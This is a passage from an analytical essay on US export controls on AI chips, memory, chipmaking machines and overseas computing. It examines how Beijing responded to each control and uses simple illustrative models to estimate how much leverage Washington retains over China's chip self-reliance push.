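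Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, told China Money Network that officials in Beijing blame the latest restrictions partly on divisions within the Trump administration. This may explain why Beijing combined threats with warmth, since it would want to keep Trump on its side against the US officials who favour a harder line. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) also reported the divisions on the eve of the meeting. Garcia Herrero thought Xi's team needed to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier officials before the G20 summit in Miami in December. If she is right, Beijing's restraint in Shenzhen was a way of resisting the controls.

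### Does the type of control matter?

China imposed its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony on 3 December 2024, the day after Washington announced a broad set of new controls. The US licence requirement for the H20, introduced in April 2025, is the clearest example of a control on finished chips.

| US measure | What it restricts | Beijing's actions |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 rules | Memory, machines and companies | Banned sales of three minerals to the United States the next day |
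| H20 licences, April 2025 | Finished chips | Nothing clearly separate from the tariff war then under way |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Companies | Announced worldwide rare-earth controls within ten days |
| Defence bill, July 2026 onwards | Machines and finished chips | A statement by the embassy |
| Data-centre rule, November 2026 | Rented computing | A threat of countermeasures |

Beijing's two strongest responses followed restrictions on companies and on goods Chinese chipmakers need to buy. It responded less strongly to the H20 requirement. This fits the idea that Beijing is protecting its home market, because Huawei benefits when Chinese buyers can't get Nvidia's chips but is hurt by losing access to memory or machines.

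Another example began in late May 2025, when Washington stopped American companies from selling chip design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, under a deal in which China agreed to speed up its approvals of rare-earth exports. Access to the software was one of the things Chinese negotiators wanted from the deal.

The pattern is far from proof, because US measures usually combine several kinds of restriction. In October 2023 Washington tightened its rules on both finished AI chips and chipmaking machines, and within days China announced new controls on graphite. Beijing may also have been responding to European trade measures, and nobody outside the Chinese government can say which part of the US package mattered most. The H20 license requirement came when both countries were already raising tariffs, so a separate Chinese response would have been hard to notice.

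How strongly Beijing reacts also depends on how likely it thinks retaliation is to succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that removing control A is worth 10 to Beijing and retaliation has a 20% chance of achieving it, while removing control B is worth 4 and the chance is 90%. Retaliating is then worth 10 × 0.2 = 2 against A and 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 against B, so Beijing would accept greater losses to fight B, even though it minds A more. The MATCH Act may resemble A, while the Affiliates Rule resembles B because it was new and Trump could suspend it with a notice.

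A strong reaction can also be a bargaining tactic. Both the October 2025 rare-earth controls and the November 2026 threat gave Beijing something to trade away, and the first worked so well that Chinese officials had good reason to try it again. The November statements appealed to the two leaders' understandings and left room for talks, as one would expect of an opening bid. Beijing also sacrificed nothing by making them, so they are much weaker evidence of how badly it wants the rule gone than the rare-earth controls were for the Affiliates Rule.

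The data-centre rule pushes Chinese AI companies towards domestic chips, just as Beijing's own limits on H200 imports do. If officials thought Huawei could serve those companies, they could have made a routine protest and accepted the rule. They may have made a threat instead because they know Huawei can't yet replace the rented chips, at least for training, and that companies such as Moonshot would fall behind without them.

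Another possible explanation is that Beijing objected to Washington deciding what Chinese companies may rent in Malaysia or Brazil. Both ministries complained about interference in China's business with other countries, and Beijing had made a similar objection to American jurisdiction over the Affiliates Rule. It would have this reason to object even if Chinese chips were plentiful.

Both reasons help explain why Beijing would turn away chips at its own ports but resist losing them abroad. When Chinese customs holds back H200s, Beijing can let more in if the shortage gets too bad, as it did in July, but it has no such control over American licences.

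## What the change does to US leverage

On the flight home from Beijing in May 2026, Trump said Xi had told him that China wanted to make its own chips. Washington had just cleared Chinese companies to buy up to 750,000 H200s, so Xi was passing up a great deal of computing power. Chris McGuire estimated in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* after the May summit that those chips would triple the AI computing power China could bring online in 2026. That is probably too high, because it implies much lower Chinese output than Epoch AI's figures do. By Epoch's figures, the H200s would provide about 85 per cent as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026.

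The control on finished chips therefore still had a large denial effect, even though Beijing seemed unwilling to concede much to get it lifted. A simple model shows how both can be true.

### What lifting a control is worth to Beijing

Beijing presumably won't concede more for the lifting of a control than the lifting is worth to it. That worth is roughly:

(computing with the control lifted − computing with it in place) × years of access − harm to domestic chipmakers

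Computing power with the control in place includes everything Chinese companies can get in other ways, from Huawei's chips to rented and smuggled ones. The harm is the orders, engineering experience and investment that Huawei, SMIC and other Chinese suppliers would lose. Officials have to weigh this harm against computing power, so the table puts both in the same units, using invented numbers throughout.

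| Situation | Computing companies could use | Computing they have | Gain a year | Years of access | Harm | Worth to Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few domestic chips | 16 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| More domestic chips | 16 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| More domestic chips, access expected to last a year | 16 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| More domestic chips, officials more protective of chipmakers | 16 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 0 |

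In the last two rows, Beijing would concede nothing, but Chinese AI companies would still have 38 per cent less computing than they could use. They would keep ordering Nvidia's chips because they would get the computing, while most of the harm would fall on Huawei and SMIC.

US leverage falls when China makes more of its own chips, distrusts American supply more, or becomes more eager to protect Huawei. Only the first of these also reduces the denial effect, so a fall in leverage is poor evidence that Chinese factories have caught up.

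Tightening one control can also make lifting another worth more to Beijing. Suppose 3 of the 10 units in the last row come from data centres abroad, and Washington cuts them off. Chinese companies then have 7 units, the gain from lifting the control on finished chips rises from 6 a year to 9, and the worth of that gain to Beijing rises from 0 to 9 × 3 − 18 = 9. Washington's November restrictions on rented computing may therefore have made the H200 more attractive to Beijing.

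The model is crude. A one-year opening would probably do Huawei less harm than a three-year one, although engineers who return to Nvidia's software for a year may not switch back to Huawei's. The model also treats computing in 2027 as no more valuable than computing in 2029, which would be wrong if officials think the next two years will decide the AI race.

### Finished chips

US leverage has shrunk most for finished chips in the H200's class. Buying them would give China much more computing power, but Beijing expects Huawei to need those customers later and doubts that Washington would keep supplying the chips. EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026) summarises a Heritage Foundation commentary that describes the Chinese government as wanting Nvidia out of the market in the long run but needing its chips now.

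This reluctance may not be new. Rush Doshi, who worked on Joe Biden's summits with Xi, said at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing that Xi had told Biden much the same thing about making chips at home. Washington may therefore never have had as much leverage here as demand from Chinese companies suggested.

US leverage also depends on how many chips are on offer. The first 10,000 H200s a company receives go to training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while later ones are increasingly used for work that Huawei's chips could do. Beijing might concede something small for a few tens of thousands of H200s but nothing for half a million. This is consistent with the quotas it set in the summer.

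Nobody has tested what China would concede for the B300. Each chip would bring China a greater gain but also do more harm to its push for self-reliance, because customers would have even less reason to put up with Huawei's hardware.

### High-bandwidth memory

Foreign memory would help Huawei make more chips. If Washington let Huawei buy 2 million stacks, they would be enough for 400,000 more Ascend 950DTs, assuming each uses four stacks and 80 per cent of chips survive packaging. Those chips would have the computing power of about 200,000 H100s, only a third of that of the 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong. Beijing would probably still value the memory more, because SMIC and Huawei would gain orders and most of the harm would fall on CXMT and a few smaller companies.

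Chinese negotiators reportedly asked for relief from export controls on memory in 2025, which supports this. The leverage will decline as CXMT expands, but on Epoch AI's projections Chinese memory will still be scarce in 2028. However, Washington would find the leverage hard to use, because members of Congress who object to selling Nvidia's chips to China would be unlikely to prefer helping Huawei make its own.

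### Machines and servicing

A chipmaking machine keeps working after Washington blocks further sales. The years of access in the model therefore equal the machine's working life, provided that its maker keeps servicing it. This should make machines worth more to Beijing than their immediate effect on output suggests.

The harm to Chinese suppliers depends on the type of machine. Those that make etching and cleaning equipment would lose orders to American competitors, although Beijing already reserves part of the market for them. Chinese lithography suppliers have much less to lose. An EUV machine could be worth more to China than any other item on the control list, but selling one would permanently give up much of what the controls deny China, so Washington has little reason to offer it.

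A ban on servicing is more useful as a threat because it would affect factories that are already running. SMIC's trouble with maintenance in 2025 suggests that yields could suffer within months. Washington could probably use this threat only once, though, because a factory that had lost its service engineers would replace the machines as soon as it could.

### Overseas computing

Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that data centres abroad supply about 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected this capacity to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase would be about twice the computing power of the chips Huawei makes in 2026.

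The November rule quickly disrupted these plans. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that reduced access could make a future version of its Hunyuan model take longer to develop and that it "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Kok and colleagues also report that bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre meant to serve ByteDance. Both executives spoke to investors within days of the rule, before anyone knew how strictly Washington would enforce it, so their warnings are better evidence of dependence than of the eventual damage.

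Lifting this control would do Huawei little harm for now, because it can't fill its existing orders. An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that DeepSeek and other buyers were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. But the rule pushes companies towards Huawei's software, so Beijing benefits somewhat from a measure it opposes.

Smuggling makes the size of the gain uncertain. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress expected rented chips to provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. That implies roughly 600,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that the restricted Nvidia chips that have already reached China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each chip draws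 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, that is about a million chips, many presumably more powerful than an H100. If the higher estimate is right, China has more computing to fall back on, and US leverage and the denial effect are both smaller than they look.

| Control | Leverage left | Main reason | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Considerable | Relief would help Huawei and SMIC | CXMT's expansion |
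| Lithography machines and servicing | Considerable, but untested | China has no adequate substitute | Domestic machines, probably after 2030 |
| Overseas computing | Moderate | It supplies about 30 per cent of Chinese computing | More domestic chips, or lax enforcement |
| Etching and cleaning machines | Limited | Chinese suppliers want the orders | Further domestic progress |
| H200-class chips | Little | Beijing itself limits imports | Already small |

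The order of the top two is debatable. Chinese negotiators may have left lithography machines out of their 2025 request only because they expected Washington to refuse.

### Whether Beijing can believe American offers and threats

An offer of chips is worth less if the buyer expects Washington to withdraw it. If there is a 50 per cent chance each year that Washington ends access after that year, access lasts two years on average. At 20 per cent, it lasts five. In the last row of the model, where the gain is 6 a year and the total harm is 18, two years of access would leave Beijing worse off by 6, while five years would leave it better off by 12. Washington could therefore regain some leverage by making its promise more reliable, without changing the chips on offer.

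Washington is moving toward tighter controls. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said of any route for advanced chips to reach China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of putting national security at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A few days earlier, Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had said that sales of the next generation of chips would face more rigorous procedures (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

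Trump himself seems more willing to sell. Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November after Trump lobbied for his return. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that Beijing would take this as a sign that Trump "believes in tech exports to China". But Trump leaves office in January 2029, and Congress may restrict what he can offer well before then, while a Chinese company choosing chips for its next data centres has to plan further ahead.

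Threats of new controls give Washington more leverage, because Beijing's main request in 2026 was apparently for it to stop adding them. Jon Czin, a former White House official, argued in Brookings' *What Beijing got from the Trump-Xi summit* (2026) that China promoted the phrase "constructive strategic stability" partly to keep the United States from taking further competitive steps, including export controls. McGuire said in May that the Trump administration had not updated the controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines, which its predecessor had tightened about once a year. He thought Beijing benefited greatly from this freeze and wanted it to continue.

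Threatening new export controls gives the US leverage only if China believes that concessions will prevent them. Congress makes new controls more likely, but Trump can't promise that it will drop them. Two months of calm after the September summit also didn't prevent the data-centre rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing recognised that US agencies had "different practices" and was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. Chinese officials will concede less if they come to think that controls will arrive regardless.

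### Rare earths

The United States also has to consider how China could retaliate against its threats. China mined 59 per cent of the world's rare earths in 2024 and refined 91 per cent, according to *Trump-Xi Summit* (Chmura, 2026). Heidi Crebo-Rediker said at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing that car production in the United States and Europe nearly stopped when Beijing restricted supplies in the spring of 2025. She added that the United States had since used up many of its advanced weapons in the Middle East and needed rare earths to replace them.

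This can cancel out leverage Washington would otherwise have. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new control on servicing would do Beijing 10 units of harm and Chinese retaliation would do the United States 12. Beijing would still like to avoid the control, but has reason to doubt that Washington will impose it. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in autumn 2025, a few weeks after China announced its wider rare-earth controls.

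China's position also has limits. Washington adopted the data-centre rule in November 2026 despite the risk to US rare-earth supplies. On 24 November, a week after threatening countermeasures, Beijing extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The extension lasts only until 10 January, when the trade truce also expires. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American move went further.

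Each time China restricts mineral exports, other countries have more reason to mine and refine their own. Many critics say American export controls likewise give China more reason to make its own chips. New refineries take years to build, though, so US dependence on Chinese rare earths will probably restrain Washington for the rest of Trump's term.

### Do the controls speed up self-reliance?

Jensen Huang has made the best-known case for selling to China. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he argued in remarks prepared for a House interview on 1 December that keeping American suppliers out would give Huawei a protected market in which to build its scale, technologies and standards. He compared this to 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States gave up its lead. Two days later, he told the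 Senate that the country is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

The best evidence for his view is what Chinese developers have done since losing reliable access to Nvidia. DeepSeek has released Ascend versions of its programming tools, and MiniMax designed a model around Huawei's chips. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports one researcher's estimate that moving an established operation to Chinese chips adds at least 50 per cent to a project's time and cost. The added time and cost keep companies with Nvidia while they can still buy from it, but Nvidia loses much of its advantage once they have switched.

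The comparison with 5G is less persuasive. Huawei became the leading supplier of mobile network equipment while it could still buy American chips, so open trade didn't stop it. The lost sales have not visibly held Nvidia back. Huang said in May 2025 that China's AI market was worth $50 billion, less than 12 per cent of what Nvidia's data-centre business now earns in a year at its latest quarterly rate, though the market has surely grown since then.

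Chinese experts often agree with Huang in public. Those quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) said American pressure could accelerate the move to domestic chips. State media would have reason to print this whether or not it was true. Tao's report in the same newspaper a week later is more telling, because the Chinese analysts in it thought tighter controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing.

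Defenders of the controls think their purpose is to maintain the gap in computing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in July: "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." Before the September summit, Harding urged Trump in *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026) to reject any agreement that weakened the controls on chips or chipmaking machines. FDD's *U.S.-China Summit Underlines Stalemate Between Washington and Beijing* (2026) called for stronger controls. On this view, Washington should not be selling H200s whatever Beijing offers in return, so it hardly matters that Beijing would offer little.

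They can point to Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's 2026 output has less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's, and to the warnings from Tencent and Alibaba. Like Huang, Amodei has a commercial interest, because Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies.

The critics' best reply is that the gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. In May, McGuire, who supports strict controls, estimated that China was about eight months behind in models. If a country with so few chips can stay that close, denying it more chips may achieve little. Defenders answer that Chinese companies kept up partly by using rented or smuggled Nvidia chips. Lian Jye Su, an Omdia analyst, says in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) that Chinese companies still train their models on cutting-edge Nvidia chips. The November rule will help test the defenders'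 answer. It will look stronger if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, as a CNBC report cited by Tao suggests they could. However, American companies' efforts to prevent distillation may also contribute to a wider gap.

The two sides also disagree about what to do with an advantage that may not last. Harding cites analysts who think China's AI industry will no longer be short of computing power in 24 to 36 months. If so, any remaining US leverage will lose value each year, so there is reason to trade it soon for something durable, such as guaranteed supplies of rare earths. But if AI keeps improving as fast as it has in 2026, two or three years could be decisive, and no plausible Chinese concession would be worth losing the lead. The choice depends more on how much those years matter than on SMIC's progress.

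### Would China have done it anyway?

China was pursuing self-reliance in chips long before the October 2022 controls. In 2014 the government set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan (then $22 billion), and in 2019 it added a second of 204 billion yuan. The Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, became associated with a target of making 70 per cent of the country's chips at home by 2025. CXMT and Cambricon were both founded in 2016, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, before the United States put it on the Entity List.

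China's push for chip self-reliance produced disappointing results for years. The research firm IC Insights calculated that factories in China, many of them foreign-owned, made only about 16 per cent of the chips the country used in 2020. Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips, and Chinese chipmakers preferred American, Dutch and Japanese machines. The government wanted self-reliance, but companies had little reason to pay for it until Washington made foreign supplies unreliable. In 2024 the government set up a third national chip fund, of 344 billion yuan.

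In 2015 Washington stopped Intel from supplying processors for Chinese supercomputers. A year later China unveiled the world's fastest supercomputer, which ran on Chinese processors. Design work must have begun before the ban, so the ban can't have caused the project, though it may have helped the project get support. The Chinese processors never became a serious commercial rival to Intel's.

Restrictions on finished chips probably gave Huawei customers, while those on machines and memory limited how many chips it could make for them. SMIC reportedly ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018. If the Dutch government had let ASML deliver it and others like it, SMIC would probably make more and better AI chips today, but China would rely more on foreign equipment.

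Since Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, more customers won't raise its output much in 2027, but they will let it charge higher prices, which helps pay for research and new factories. Selling H200s to China would reduce that income somewhat. It is unlikely to persuade Beijing to give up on domestic chips, because Xi told two American presidents that he wanted China to make its own, and his government began funding the effort long before either took office.
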